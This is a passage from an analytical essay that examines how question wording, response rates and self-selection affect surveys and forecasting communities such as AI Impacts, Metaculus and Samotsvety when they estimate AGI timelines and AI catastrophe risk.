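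The 69-year gap between the two dates is hard to justify, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. AI Impacts decided at random who got which question, so the gap was not caused by different kinds of people answering each one. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they point to differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that machines would be among the last to master. Thinking of a very hard case first may have made them more cautious.

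The wording of the question affected forecasts even for a single milestone. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks, along with years for two other probabilities. The other half gave the probability that machines would do so within 10, 20 or 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

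These differences are larger than the bias that self-selection would plausibly cause. In the invented example of a forecasting site, self-selection shifted the average forecast by about five years. Here the wording alone moved the date by 17 years in one case and 69 in the other. Someone can therefore make AI researchers sound excited by quoting 2047 or sceptical by quoting 2116.

Changes over time are more informative, because AI Impacts kept its wording almost the same. The forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts had also started inviting researchers who published in four more venues, but the views of those from the original two were very similar to those of the whole sample.

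Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that results from a 2024 wave were coming soon. AI Impacts still listed none on its blog in January 2026. The latest forecast dates it had published by then were collected in October 2023, before AI agents did much of the work in AI laboratories. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more recent forecasts, but its organisers recruited particular experts instead of surveying the field.

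### What the 5% measures

AI Impacts measured concern about catastrophe in two ways. It asked all respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%. It also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions, with these results.

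| What AI might cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways that advances in AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet its median probability was 10%, compared with 5% for all of them, and it was also twice as high in 2022. People often judge an event more likely when its description includes a cause, so the difference may reflect the wording of the questions as much as any belief about AI.

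The figure also covers "disempowerment", a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. AI Impacts concedes that extinction may account for little of the probability, since some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Headlines in January 2024 nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 38% chose faster, 35% slower and 27% the current pace. About 70% wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. A majority also rated the problem Stuart Russell describes, in which an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want, as very important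 or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament drew heavily on the effective altruism community, yet its AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, lower than the 5% in this much broader sample. The tournament's question, unlike the survey's, excluded disempowerment and set a deadline, so the comparison does not show that the tournament's experts were less worried. It does give some reason to doubt that ties to effective altruism explain their whole estimate.

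*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey that found less concern. Researchers contacted 2,652 authors from two conferences, mostly in autumn 2019, and 373 answered the question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so the lower figure in 2019 may reflect who answered more than a change of mind.

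### What worries researchers most

The 3% comes from a survey by University College London. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random 99,516 of them to take part in the summer of 2024. They offered no payment. The final dataset had 4,260 responses, and they published their analysis in March 2026.

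To avoid asking for predictions, one survey used an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, the most common worry, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth at 3.4%, below hype at 5.1%.

The ranking depends on how the team sorted the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and that the 3% "doesn’t tell the full story". Another category, "alignment and control", held 4.0% of answers. Three others also contained worries that concerned researchers share: "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One answer under "safety" was that AGI was approaching and "we are not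 ready". Adding these four categories to the original 3.4% gives 12%. The true total is probably lower, because one answer could go into as many as three categories and some of those answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. A broader count of the same answers could still give a figure two or three times as high as 3.4%.

The London team also asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The question gave no definition of AGI and no date, so someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2300 could both agree. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not) and less likely to worry most about hype (2%, compared with 10%).

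That result is compatible with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. O’Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher can think that AGI is inevitable but needs a new idea first, and LeCun's own company assumes this in looking for one. The AAAI result supports his claim that present methods lack something, but it gives no date for AGI. The meaning of "current AI approaches" has also changed as companies have added new kinds of training.

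In the same survey, 77% of respondents would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. We cannot infer from this how large they thought the risks were.

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's social risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9%, was "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive, 28.8% ambiguous and 9.5% sceptical. These labels describe attitudes to AI's effects on society, so a "sceptical" scientist here might be very worried. Among the public, only 21.2% were ambivalent and 4.4% positive. The ambivalent scientists resemble the AI Impacts respondents who gave substantial chances to both very good and very bad outcomes.

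### Why the two figures are compatible

AI Impacts asked researchers for a probability, while the London team asked for a single top concern, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her greatest worry. Extinction would be far worse, but misinformation is certain and she sees it every day.

The AI Impacts survey contains direct evidence that researchers think this way. Its organisers asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and manipulation of public opinion ranked second, with 79%. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked about seventh. The London team found roughly the same order of worries, even though the AI Impacts respondents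 gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome.

The London survey shows that few respondents put existential risk first among their worries, but not how many put it second or would give it a 5% chance. The result would contradict the 5% figure only if naming another worry implied that existential risk was negligible. Karanam comes close to assuming this in her title, where she asks whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers that the survey "suggests not".

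O'Donovan and colleagues also take the variety of worries as a sign that people close to the technology are more uncertain about it, in line with MacKenzie's certainty trough. But a list of top worries shows only that people disagree, not how unsure each person is. AI Impacts measured uncertainty more directly by letting each respondent spread probability across several outcomes. In 2023, 64% gave some chance to both the extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

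### Objections to the questions

In 2023 Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined AI Impacts' invitation to take its survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that for some of them respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and said almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion.

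This is a fair criticism of the question about long-run outcomes. Someone who gives such machines a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of disaster if they do, would answer 10% although her overall estimate is 5%. But the three direct questions did not assume that the machines would exist, and their medians were no lower. Some respondents may have carried the assumption over, because the direct questions came at the end of the survey.

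Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. Of the three versions of the direct question, the one that named a mechanism, people's inability to control AI, had the highest median. Leaving out the mechanism therefore probably did not raise the medians of the other two, although "inability to control" is still vague.

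Dietterich's other objection is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully, and the survey does not ask them to defend their numbers. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, and notes that similar questions received different answers. Grace replies that governments have to act on guesses about AI anyway, and that the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Her second point holds even if every forecast in the survey is poor, because it concerns what researchers believe.

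Critics also distrust AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues describe it as focused on existential risk, and its funders include Open Philanthropy, which supports much of the work on AI risk. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she had written to defend the arguments against extinction by AI. She also said that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder.

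Nobody can verify survey organisers' motives, but other organisers' results provide some check. In 2022 a separate team asked people who had published in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. That survey also had a low response rate, but it suggests that researchers express substantial concern even when AI Impacts isn't asking the questions. The London team also has a point of view, since it calls existential risks speculative and wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

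### Grace's replies on who answered

A larger worry is that people alarmed by AI were keener to respond. Grace's first reply is that most people could not have known the survey would ask about extinction. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It was clearly better than the invitation to the survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Their letter to the hundred most cited AI researchers said that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, whose subtitle mentioned dangers. But they also urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

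AI Impacts' invitation included the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which the press had covered widely. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including those of MIRI and Bostrom's institute, and between 8% and 9% of people responded whichever logo she used. She changed other details at the same time, so this is only weak evidence that recognising the organisations made no difference.

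A vague invitation also can't prevent self-selection by people who decide whether to take part after seeing the questions, as Dietterich did. In 2023, 492 people, 15% of those who opened the survey, answered nothing. They could look at three pages before they had to enter an answer, and the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts considers the possible bias from this group small. Many of them probably left for ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. The bias would be largest if all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. The share giving it at least 5% would then fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%.

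Grace's second reply is that hardly anyone dropped out in 2023. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if the missing people were all among the least worried, the medians would still be 5%. This settles the question of drop-out for 2023, but not for 2022, when only 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished.

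She also takes the low drop-out rate as a sign that few people had stayed away because they disliked the subject. If many had, she argues, others should have left when they reached the questions about extinction. This is less convincing, because someone who is halfway through and expects $50 has a reason to continue that someone deciding whether to start does not. Van Erven, for example, disliked the questions but still counts as a respondent.

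Her third reply concerns respondents who said they had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm about it.

This is the best of the three replies, and another calculation supports it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about these effects "a great deal". Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents did too, so an influx of committed activists does not explain the 5% figure.

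But the reply shows only that enthusiasts did not dominate the answers, and sceptics may still be missing. A researcher who finds the subject silly may have thought about it very little and also ignored the email invitation. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they did so. Twelve replied, and two of them did not want to encourage campaigns to slow AI or draw attention away from present problems. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how common such motives are, but both motives suggest that some sceptics stayed away.

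The reply also has a cost. It relies on people who had barely considered the question, and their answers say the least about what expertise in AI teaches. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median, 9%. As in Field's survey, the worry may have come before the thinking. (One table in the Grace and colleagues preprint shows a much larger difference, with 71% of the more thoughtful group and 34% of the less thoughtful one giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. It is hard to reconcile with the next table, where the median for that outcome is 5% in both groups.)

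AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. This fits what Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected. She ignored her invitation and thought junior people would be more likely to answer. But industry and academic researchers gave the same median risk, and respondents' citation counts made no significant difference to the dates they forecast. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and respondents who had studied there expected machines to do all tasks 11 years earlier than others did and gave a higher median risk. Correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would make the field look slightly more alarmed. These comparisons cannot show whether sceptics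 were less likely to respond than other people of the same age, country and employer.

### How far the missing answers could move the results

AI Impacts has criticised the London survey on the same grounds. In its FAQ, it gives that survey's response rate as 4%, against 15% for its own, and complains that the London team reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. The 4% is the 4,260 analysed responses divided by all 99,516 invitations. O’Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they count everyone who started. Counting only people who finished gives about 5% for the London survey and 14% for the AI Impacts survey. The London team accepts that its respondents probably do not represent the field perfectly.

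The London team invited 99,516 people and received 3,718 usable answers to its question about worries. About 126 of those answers named existential risk. If none of the other 95,798 people would have named it, the share among everyone invited would be 0.13% (126 out of 99,516). If all of them would have, the share would be 96.4% (95,924 out of 99,516). Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, and the survey alone cannot narrow them without assumptions about the people who gave no usable answer.

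Applying the 3.4% figure to the whole field assumes that people who did not answer have the same worries, on average, as those who did. If they do, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way. But the assumption is unlikely to be exactly true, since people with strong feelings about AI have more reason to answer an unpaid survey about it.

A weaker assumption limits how different the two groups could be. Suppose people whose top worry is existential risk were *k* times as likely as everyone else to give a usable answer. The odds that a respondent has this worry would then be *k* times the odds in the whole group, so dividing the observed odds by *k* gives the true odds. The same method works for the AI Impacts respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

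| How likely these people were to respond, compared with others | True share in London whose top worry is existential risk | True share for AI Impacts giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 1.2% | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 1.7% | 41% |
| Equally likely | 3.4% | 58% |
| Half as likely | 6.6% | 73% |
| A third as likely | 9.5% | 80% |

A threefold difference would be larger than any gap AI Impacts found between demographic groups, and it seems unlikely that a person's main worry about AI affects whether she answers an email much more than her job does. It is still possible, because the London team didn't pay respondents, so interest in the subject could have had more influence on who answered. The direction of the difference is also uncertain. People who fear extinction may have been eager to say so, or they may have ignored a survey from a centre for responsible innovation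 because they expected it to be about something else.

The main London finding holds either way. For existential risk to be the top worry of half the people invited, people with that worry would have to be about 28 times less likely to respond than everyone else. Even if a broader count of the answers put the figure among respondents at the full 12%, and worried people were only a third as likely to respond, the share among everyone invited would be about 29%. The survey is therefore good evidence that most AI researchers worry more about something else, but poor evidence that the proportion who put existential risk first is 3% rather than 1% or 10%.

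The AI Impacts median is less secure, because only 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If those researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up only half of the field, and any larger difference would put the true median below 5%. Differences of that size are common in surveys. But even if they were three times as likely to respond, nearly a third of all researchers would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

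The worst-case bounds for that share are about 8% and 94% of the people AI Impacts reached. Even the lower bound supports Grace's claim that concern exists inside the field, because it counts only the roughly 1,560 researchers who gave such an answer and assumes that everyone who didn't answer would have disagreed.

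## Who takes part in AI forecasting communities, and what do they predict?

AI Impacts could count the researchers who didn't answer its emails, but Metaculus is open to anyone and has no list of the people who could have joined and didn't. How much this matters depends on how the site combines forecasts, how its questions define AGI, and who its members are.

### How Metaculus pools forecasts

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright started Metaculus in 2015. Its users enter their probabilities directly, whereas people in a prediction market buy and sell shares in an outcome. For a question about a date, each user sets a probability curve over the years and can change it at any time. The site combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and normally leaves out bots.

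About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI, but the weighting gives someone who entered a date in 2021 and never came back much less influence than someone who updates every month. The people who update often are presumably those most interested in AI, so the weighting adds to the self-selection.

Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not sway the rest. But its AGI questions opened in 2020, so newcomers can now see the group's predicted date before choosing their own. Seeing that date could pull their forecasts towards it, as seeing other people's estimates did in the 2011 experiment on general-knowledge questions. Metaculus cautions that a crowd's errors cancel out only "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".

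Forecasters earn points, medals and, in some tournaments, cash. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* describes one of the main scores, which rewards forecasters for doing better than chance and adds up their results across all the questions they answer. A user who wants a high total should therefore answer many questions quickly rather than spend a month reading about one. Forecasters also receive no points until a question resolves, and the question about general AI is due to stay open until December 2199 unless such a system arrives first.

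### What would count as AGI

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. A user who goes by Anthony (2020) wrote *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which opened in January 2020. Barnett (2020) followed in August with *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each question has four tests that a single system must pass, so a developer can't combine several specialised programs to meet them.

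| Test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, from a chatbot contest that no longer runs | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions |
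| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, after seeing fewer than ten SAT papers in training | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |

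Few people would define AGI this way. The clearest difference is the model Ferrari. A system that could do every desk job in the world would still not count as AGI under the harder question if it couldn't assemble the car.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the prize is the hardest of the four tests for weakly general AI, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the machine fail. A judge might identify a commercial chatbot, however intelligent, just by asking for something its makers forbid. The limit of ten SAT papers in the training data could also exclude very capable systems. A model trained on much of the internet has very probably seen more, and companies rarely disclose their training data, so it could get every answer right without qualifying.

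These conditions could make Metaculus's date later than the arrival of AGI in the ordinary sense. The date could also be too early, because neither list of tests includes running a long project or learning a new job. It is unclear how many forecasters have read the conditions. If many answer using their own idea of AGI, the community prediction combines forecasts of different events.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the conditions of the harder question, which can be settled by a demonstration that a single system passes every test, a credible statement by its developers that it could, or a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts of his choice. Jensen Huang's announcement about Astra was none of these, since OpenAI, not Nvidia, developed the model.

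### How the dates have moved

The community prediction has changed a great deal since the questions opened.

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet asked |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

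The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. In about a year, Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved about 25 years earlier. AI Impacts found that AI researchers' forecasts also moved earlier over the same period, but by less. The number of people forecasting weakly general AI on Metaculus grew from about 20 to 747 between 2020 and 2023, and the published dates don't show how much of the shift on Metaculus came from newcomers.

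Since 2023 the forecast for general AI has gone back and forth. In February 2025 Metaculus forecasters expected it on 4 April 2030. By that October, two months after the release of GPT-5, they had moved to 2033. In early December 2026 they expected it on 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in the February 2025 forecast, so the expected wait had fallen from five years to a little over three.

The later part of Metaculus's forecast for general AI changed most. At the end of October 2025, the forecast gave a one-in-four chance that general AI would arrive after June 2045. A year later, that date had moved almost nine years earlier, to October 2036, while the date before which general AI had a one-in-four chance of arriving had moved by less than seven months. The people who expected general AI late may have changed their minds, but the forecast would also have shifted this way if they had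 stopped updating their predictions and the weighting had gradually discounted them.

The most recent shift, of almost seven months, took about six weeks. In that time Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, and the AI Futures Project wrote in an update that an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027 after all. Somebody added that update to the Metaculus question's list of "key factors", so at least some Metaculus users read the AI Futures Project. A journalist who cites both as evidence that AGI is near may therefore be counting some of the same reasoning twice.

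In October 2026, Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI still put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing model met the conditions and that the site would eventually recognise it. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

### Early dates and a low estimate of extinction

Metaculus users expect AGI soon, but few seem to expect it to kill everyone. In late October 2026, the community prediction was a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had also estimated a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070.

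Metaculus forecasters expected AGI to change the economy a lot, so the low figure doesn't come from a belief that it would change little. They expected about 40% of Americans to be in work five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in recent years, and the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year. These forecasts are much less reliable than the AGI dates, since only 28 people forecast employment and 35 forecast growth.

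If people joined the site because they feared AI, its forecasts should show a high risk of extinction as well as early dates for AGI. But a group can lean towards early AGI without leaning towards catastrophe, since people might join because they find the technology exciting, or because they like forecasting and have been impressed by recent models.

But the two forecasts come from different sets of people. Only 168 users forecast extinction, less than a tenth of the number who forecast the date of general AI, and the most worried people may not be among them. Nobody can lose points after an extinction, so a user who cares only about her score should also put the chance as low as she can. And even if the chance of extinction within five years is low, the chance of extinction later could still be substantial, as could the chance that people survive but lose control of their future.

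### Who the forecasters are

There appears to be no public data on the ages, jobs or opinions of the people who forecast AGI on Metaculus. A staff member posting as christian announced the site's first user survey in nearly three years and promised to share what it learned, but no breakdown of the membership seems to have been published. The available evidence is about Metaculus as an organisation and the people and groups it associates with.

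Metaculus has several links to effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It lists effective altruism among its main subjects, alongside science, technology, AI, health and geopolitics. By August 2022, Metaculus had received $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and more than $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Metaculus*. Metaculus regularly advertises its tournaments and jobs on the Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other powerful technologies.

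The connection goes beyond one website. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold complains that effective altruists and rationalists (an overlapping community devoted to clear thinking) fell in love with forecasting and made it part of their culture. The forecaster wants the movement to stop funding it, which suggests that not all its members admire the forecasts.

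Organisers and funders can also influence which questions people answer. Any Metaculus user may propose a question, but moderators appointed by the site choose and edit the ones that appear, and give priority to its main subjects. This probably explains why Metaculus has so many questions about what happens after AGI. Forecasters still choose their own answers, and those who doubt the premise can enter a late date.

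None of this shows what the members believe. Open Philanthropy's grants paid for a website, and the people who use it may not know or care where the money came from. EA Forum also lists a contest with Bridgewater, a hedge fund, and a flu-forecasting challenge in support of the US Centers for Disease Control. Such events could attract people with no interest in effective altruism, some of whom may then start answering the AGI questions.

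Without better data, nobody can use Meng's formula to estimate the error in Metaculus's dates. The circumstantial evidence makes it likely that effective altruists are more common on the site than in the general population, but it gives no basis for estimating their number or adjusting the AGI date to correct for them.

### Samotsvety's forecasts

One small forecasting team, Samotsvety, did report its ties to effective altruism alongside its forecasts. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the team and mostly invited people with very strong records on forecasting sites. They also added some members through social connections, which they admit tilted the group towards effective altruism. In September 2022 Samotsvety (2022) published the pooled forecasts of 11 members. Three of the questions came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency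 exchange.

Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecast on each question and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. If the remaining forecasts were 10% and 50%, their odds would be 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean is the square root of their product, or 1/3, which corresponds to a probability of 25%, compared with an ordinary average of 30%.

He also pooled separately the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined.

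| Event | All 11 | The five less engaged members |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals takes over by 2100 | 25% | 14% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% |
| AGI arrives within 20 years | 32% | 26% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 73% | 77% |

The five gave much lower estimates of the danger but nearly the same dates for AGI. They thought AGI slightly less likely within 20 years and slightly more likely by 2100. In this group, previous involvement in effective altruism was associated with higher estimates of the danger, but not clearly with earlier dates for AGI.

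Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and individual forecasts of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The five had also been exposed to the community's ideas. Several had become more involved in effective altruism since joining, and the team had spent weekly meetings going through Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk from AI section by section. Their 14% could reflect good arguments they heard, or the influence of colleagues who were already worried.

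Metaculus's corresponding figure at the time was 2% to 2.5%, about a tenth of Samotsvety's 25%. Some of the gap probably comes from definitions, because an AI takeover might leave most people alive, whereas the Metaculus figure came from questions about disasters that kill a large share of humanity. Even the five members less engaged with effective altruism put the risk at about six times Metaculus's figure, so ties to the movement are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

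Lifland attributes this to effort and skill. He gives Metaculus's AI forecasts little weight because its scoring encourages shallow forecasts on many questions and anyone can take part. He guesses that fewer than 20% of Metaculus's AI forecasters have done as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report. Most of his own team had at least read or skimmed the report.

This is a fair criticism of the scoring, but the people who read Carlsmith's report are also self-selected. Those who find its opening argument silly are less likely to finish it, just as doubters leave a debate in Philip Trammell's account. Lifland ranks whom to trust, putting people with good judgement who have spent "a ton of time" on AI risk first, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, then his own team, then superforecasters. Few people would spend that long on a risk they had dismissed. Lifland concedes that he is biased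 in comparing his own team with superforecasters.

Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasters also differ on dates. In 2022 Samotsvety gave AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving within 20 years, and an AI takeover a one-in-four chance by the end of the century. In 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in four years, with a 1% chance of extinction soon afterwards. The forecasts used different definitions and were made four years apart, but neither group fits the stereotype of forecasters who think AGI is both imminent and likely to be fatal.

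### The community around the forecasts

Forecasters also draw on a wider network of people who study and discuss the danger from AI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the fullest critical description of this network. They argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others with overlapping interests have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge.

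Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities that hold this community together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about AI. She decides to work on reducing AI's risks, takes a job building language models, and later realises that the same community is shaping what companies and governments think. Funding helped the network grow, including money from the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, which supported many of its organisations and projects in 2022 until FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

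This account makes selection and groupthink more plausible. The student joins because she already cares about the ethics of technology, and after that her friends, reading and perhaps employer all come from one network. If she forecasts AGI on Metaculus, she may bring its assumptions with her. Those assumptions may still be right. Climate scientists also train together, read the same journals and depend on a few large funders.

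The community has hardly responded to Ahmed and colleagues. Their paper drew three comments when somebody shared it on LessWrong, a forum at the centre of the network they describe. None addressed the argument, though one complained that the introduction was hard to read and its main point hard to find. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* raises a concern similar to Ahmed and colleagues', suggesting that researchers who built their own intellectual world avoided academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths.

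One of those strengths is independent checking. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their own limitations in some depth. None cited an outside replication, audit or attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small and Navaie was the only rater, but the result implies that such checks are probably uncommon. He proposes eight principles for safety research, including independent verification. Until such checks become normal, forecasters who rely on this research may share its mistakes.

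## Do self-selected groups expect AGI sooner than recruited panels?

In October 2026, volunteers on Metaculus expected general AI in November 2030. That spring, a panel of experts whom researchers had picked and invited gave a median of 2050. Self-selection would produce a gap in this direction, but the two groups' forecasts also used different definitions, which may explain part of it.

The experts belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to survey the same people every month for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. They recruited 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members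 of the public. The AGI date comes from the panel's eighth survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares older forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with those on Metaculus. A poll of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk, is at the other extreme.

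| Group | How members came to take part | Date of forecast | What had to exist | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus volunteers | Joined the site and chose the question | October 2026 | One system that passes four tests, including assembling a model car | 2030 |
| Summit attendees | Came to the meeting, answered a poll and let the organisers publish their answers | February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of the jobs of 2025, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
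| LEAP superforecasters | Had good forecasting records and accepted an invitation | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work, as judged by most of the panel | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Were prominent in their fields and accepted an invitation | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Had published at a leading venue and answered an email | October 2023 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
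| Metaculus volunteers | Joined the site and chose the question | October 2022 | One system that passes four tests, including assembling a model car | 2040 |
| Tournament AI experts | Responded to advertisements and invitations | October 2022 | One system that passes four tests, none involving robots | 2046 |
| Tournament superforecasters | Had good forecasting records and agreed to take part | October 2022 | The same | 2060 |

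Everyone in the table chose to take part, including the members of recruited panels. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, offered experts $100 an hour for a survey that took about eight hours. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished, compared with 15% for AI Impacts.

Karger and colleagues had a list of everyone they invited, so they could compare the economists who took part with the full invited group. Participants were younger and more often European, so the researchers gave more weight to the under-represented groups, which changed the main results only slightly. They could not check whether the economists who ignored the invitation had different opinions about AI.

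### The summit on existential risk

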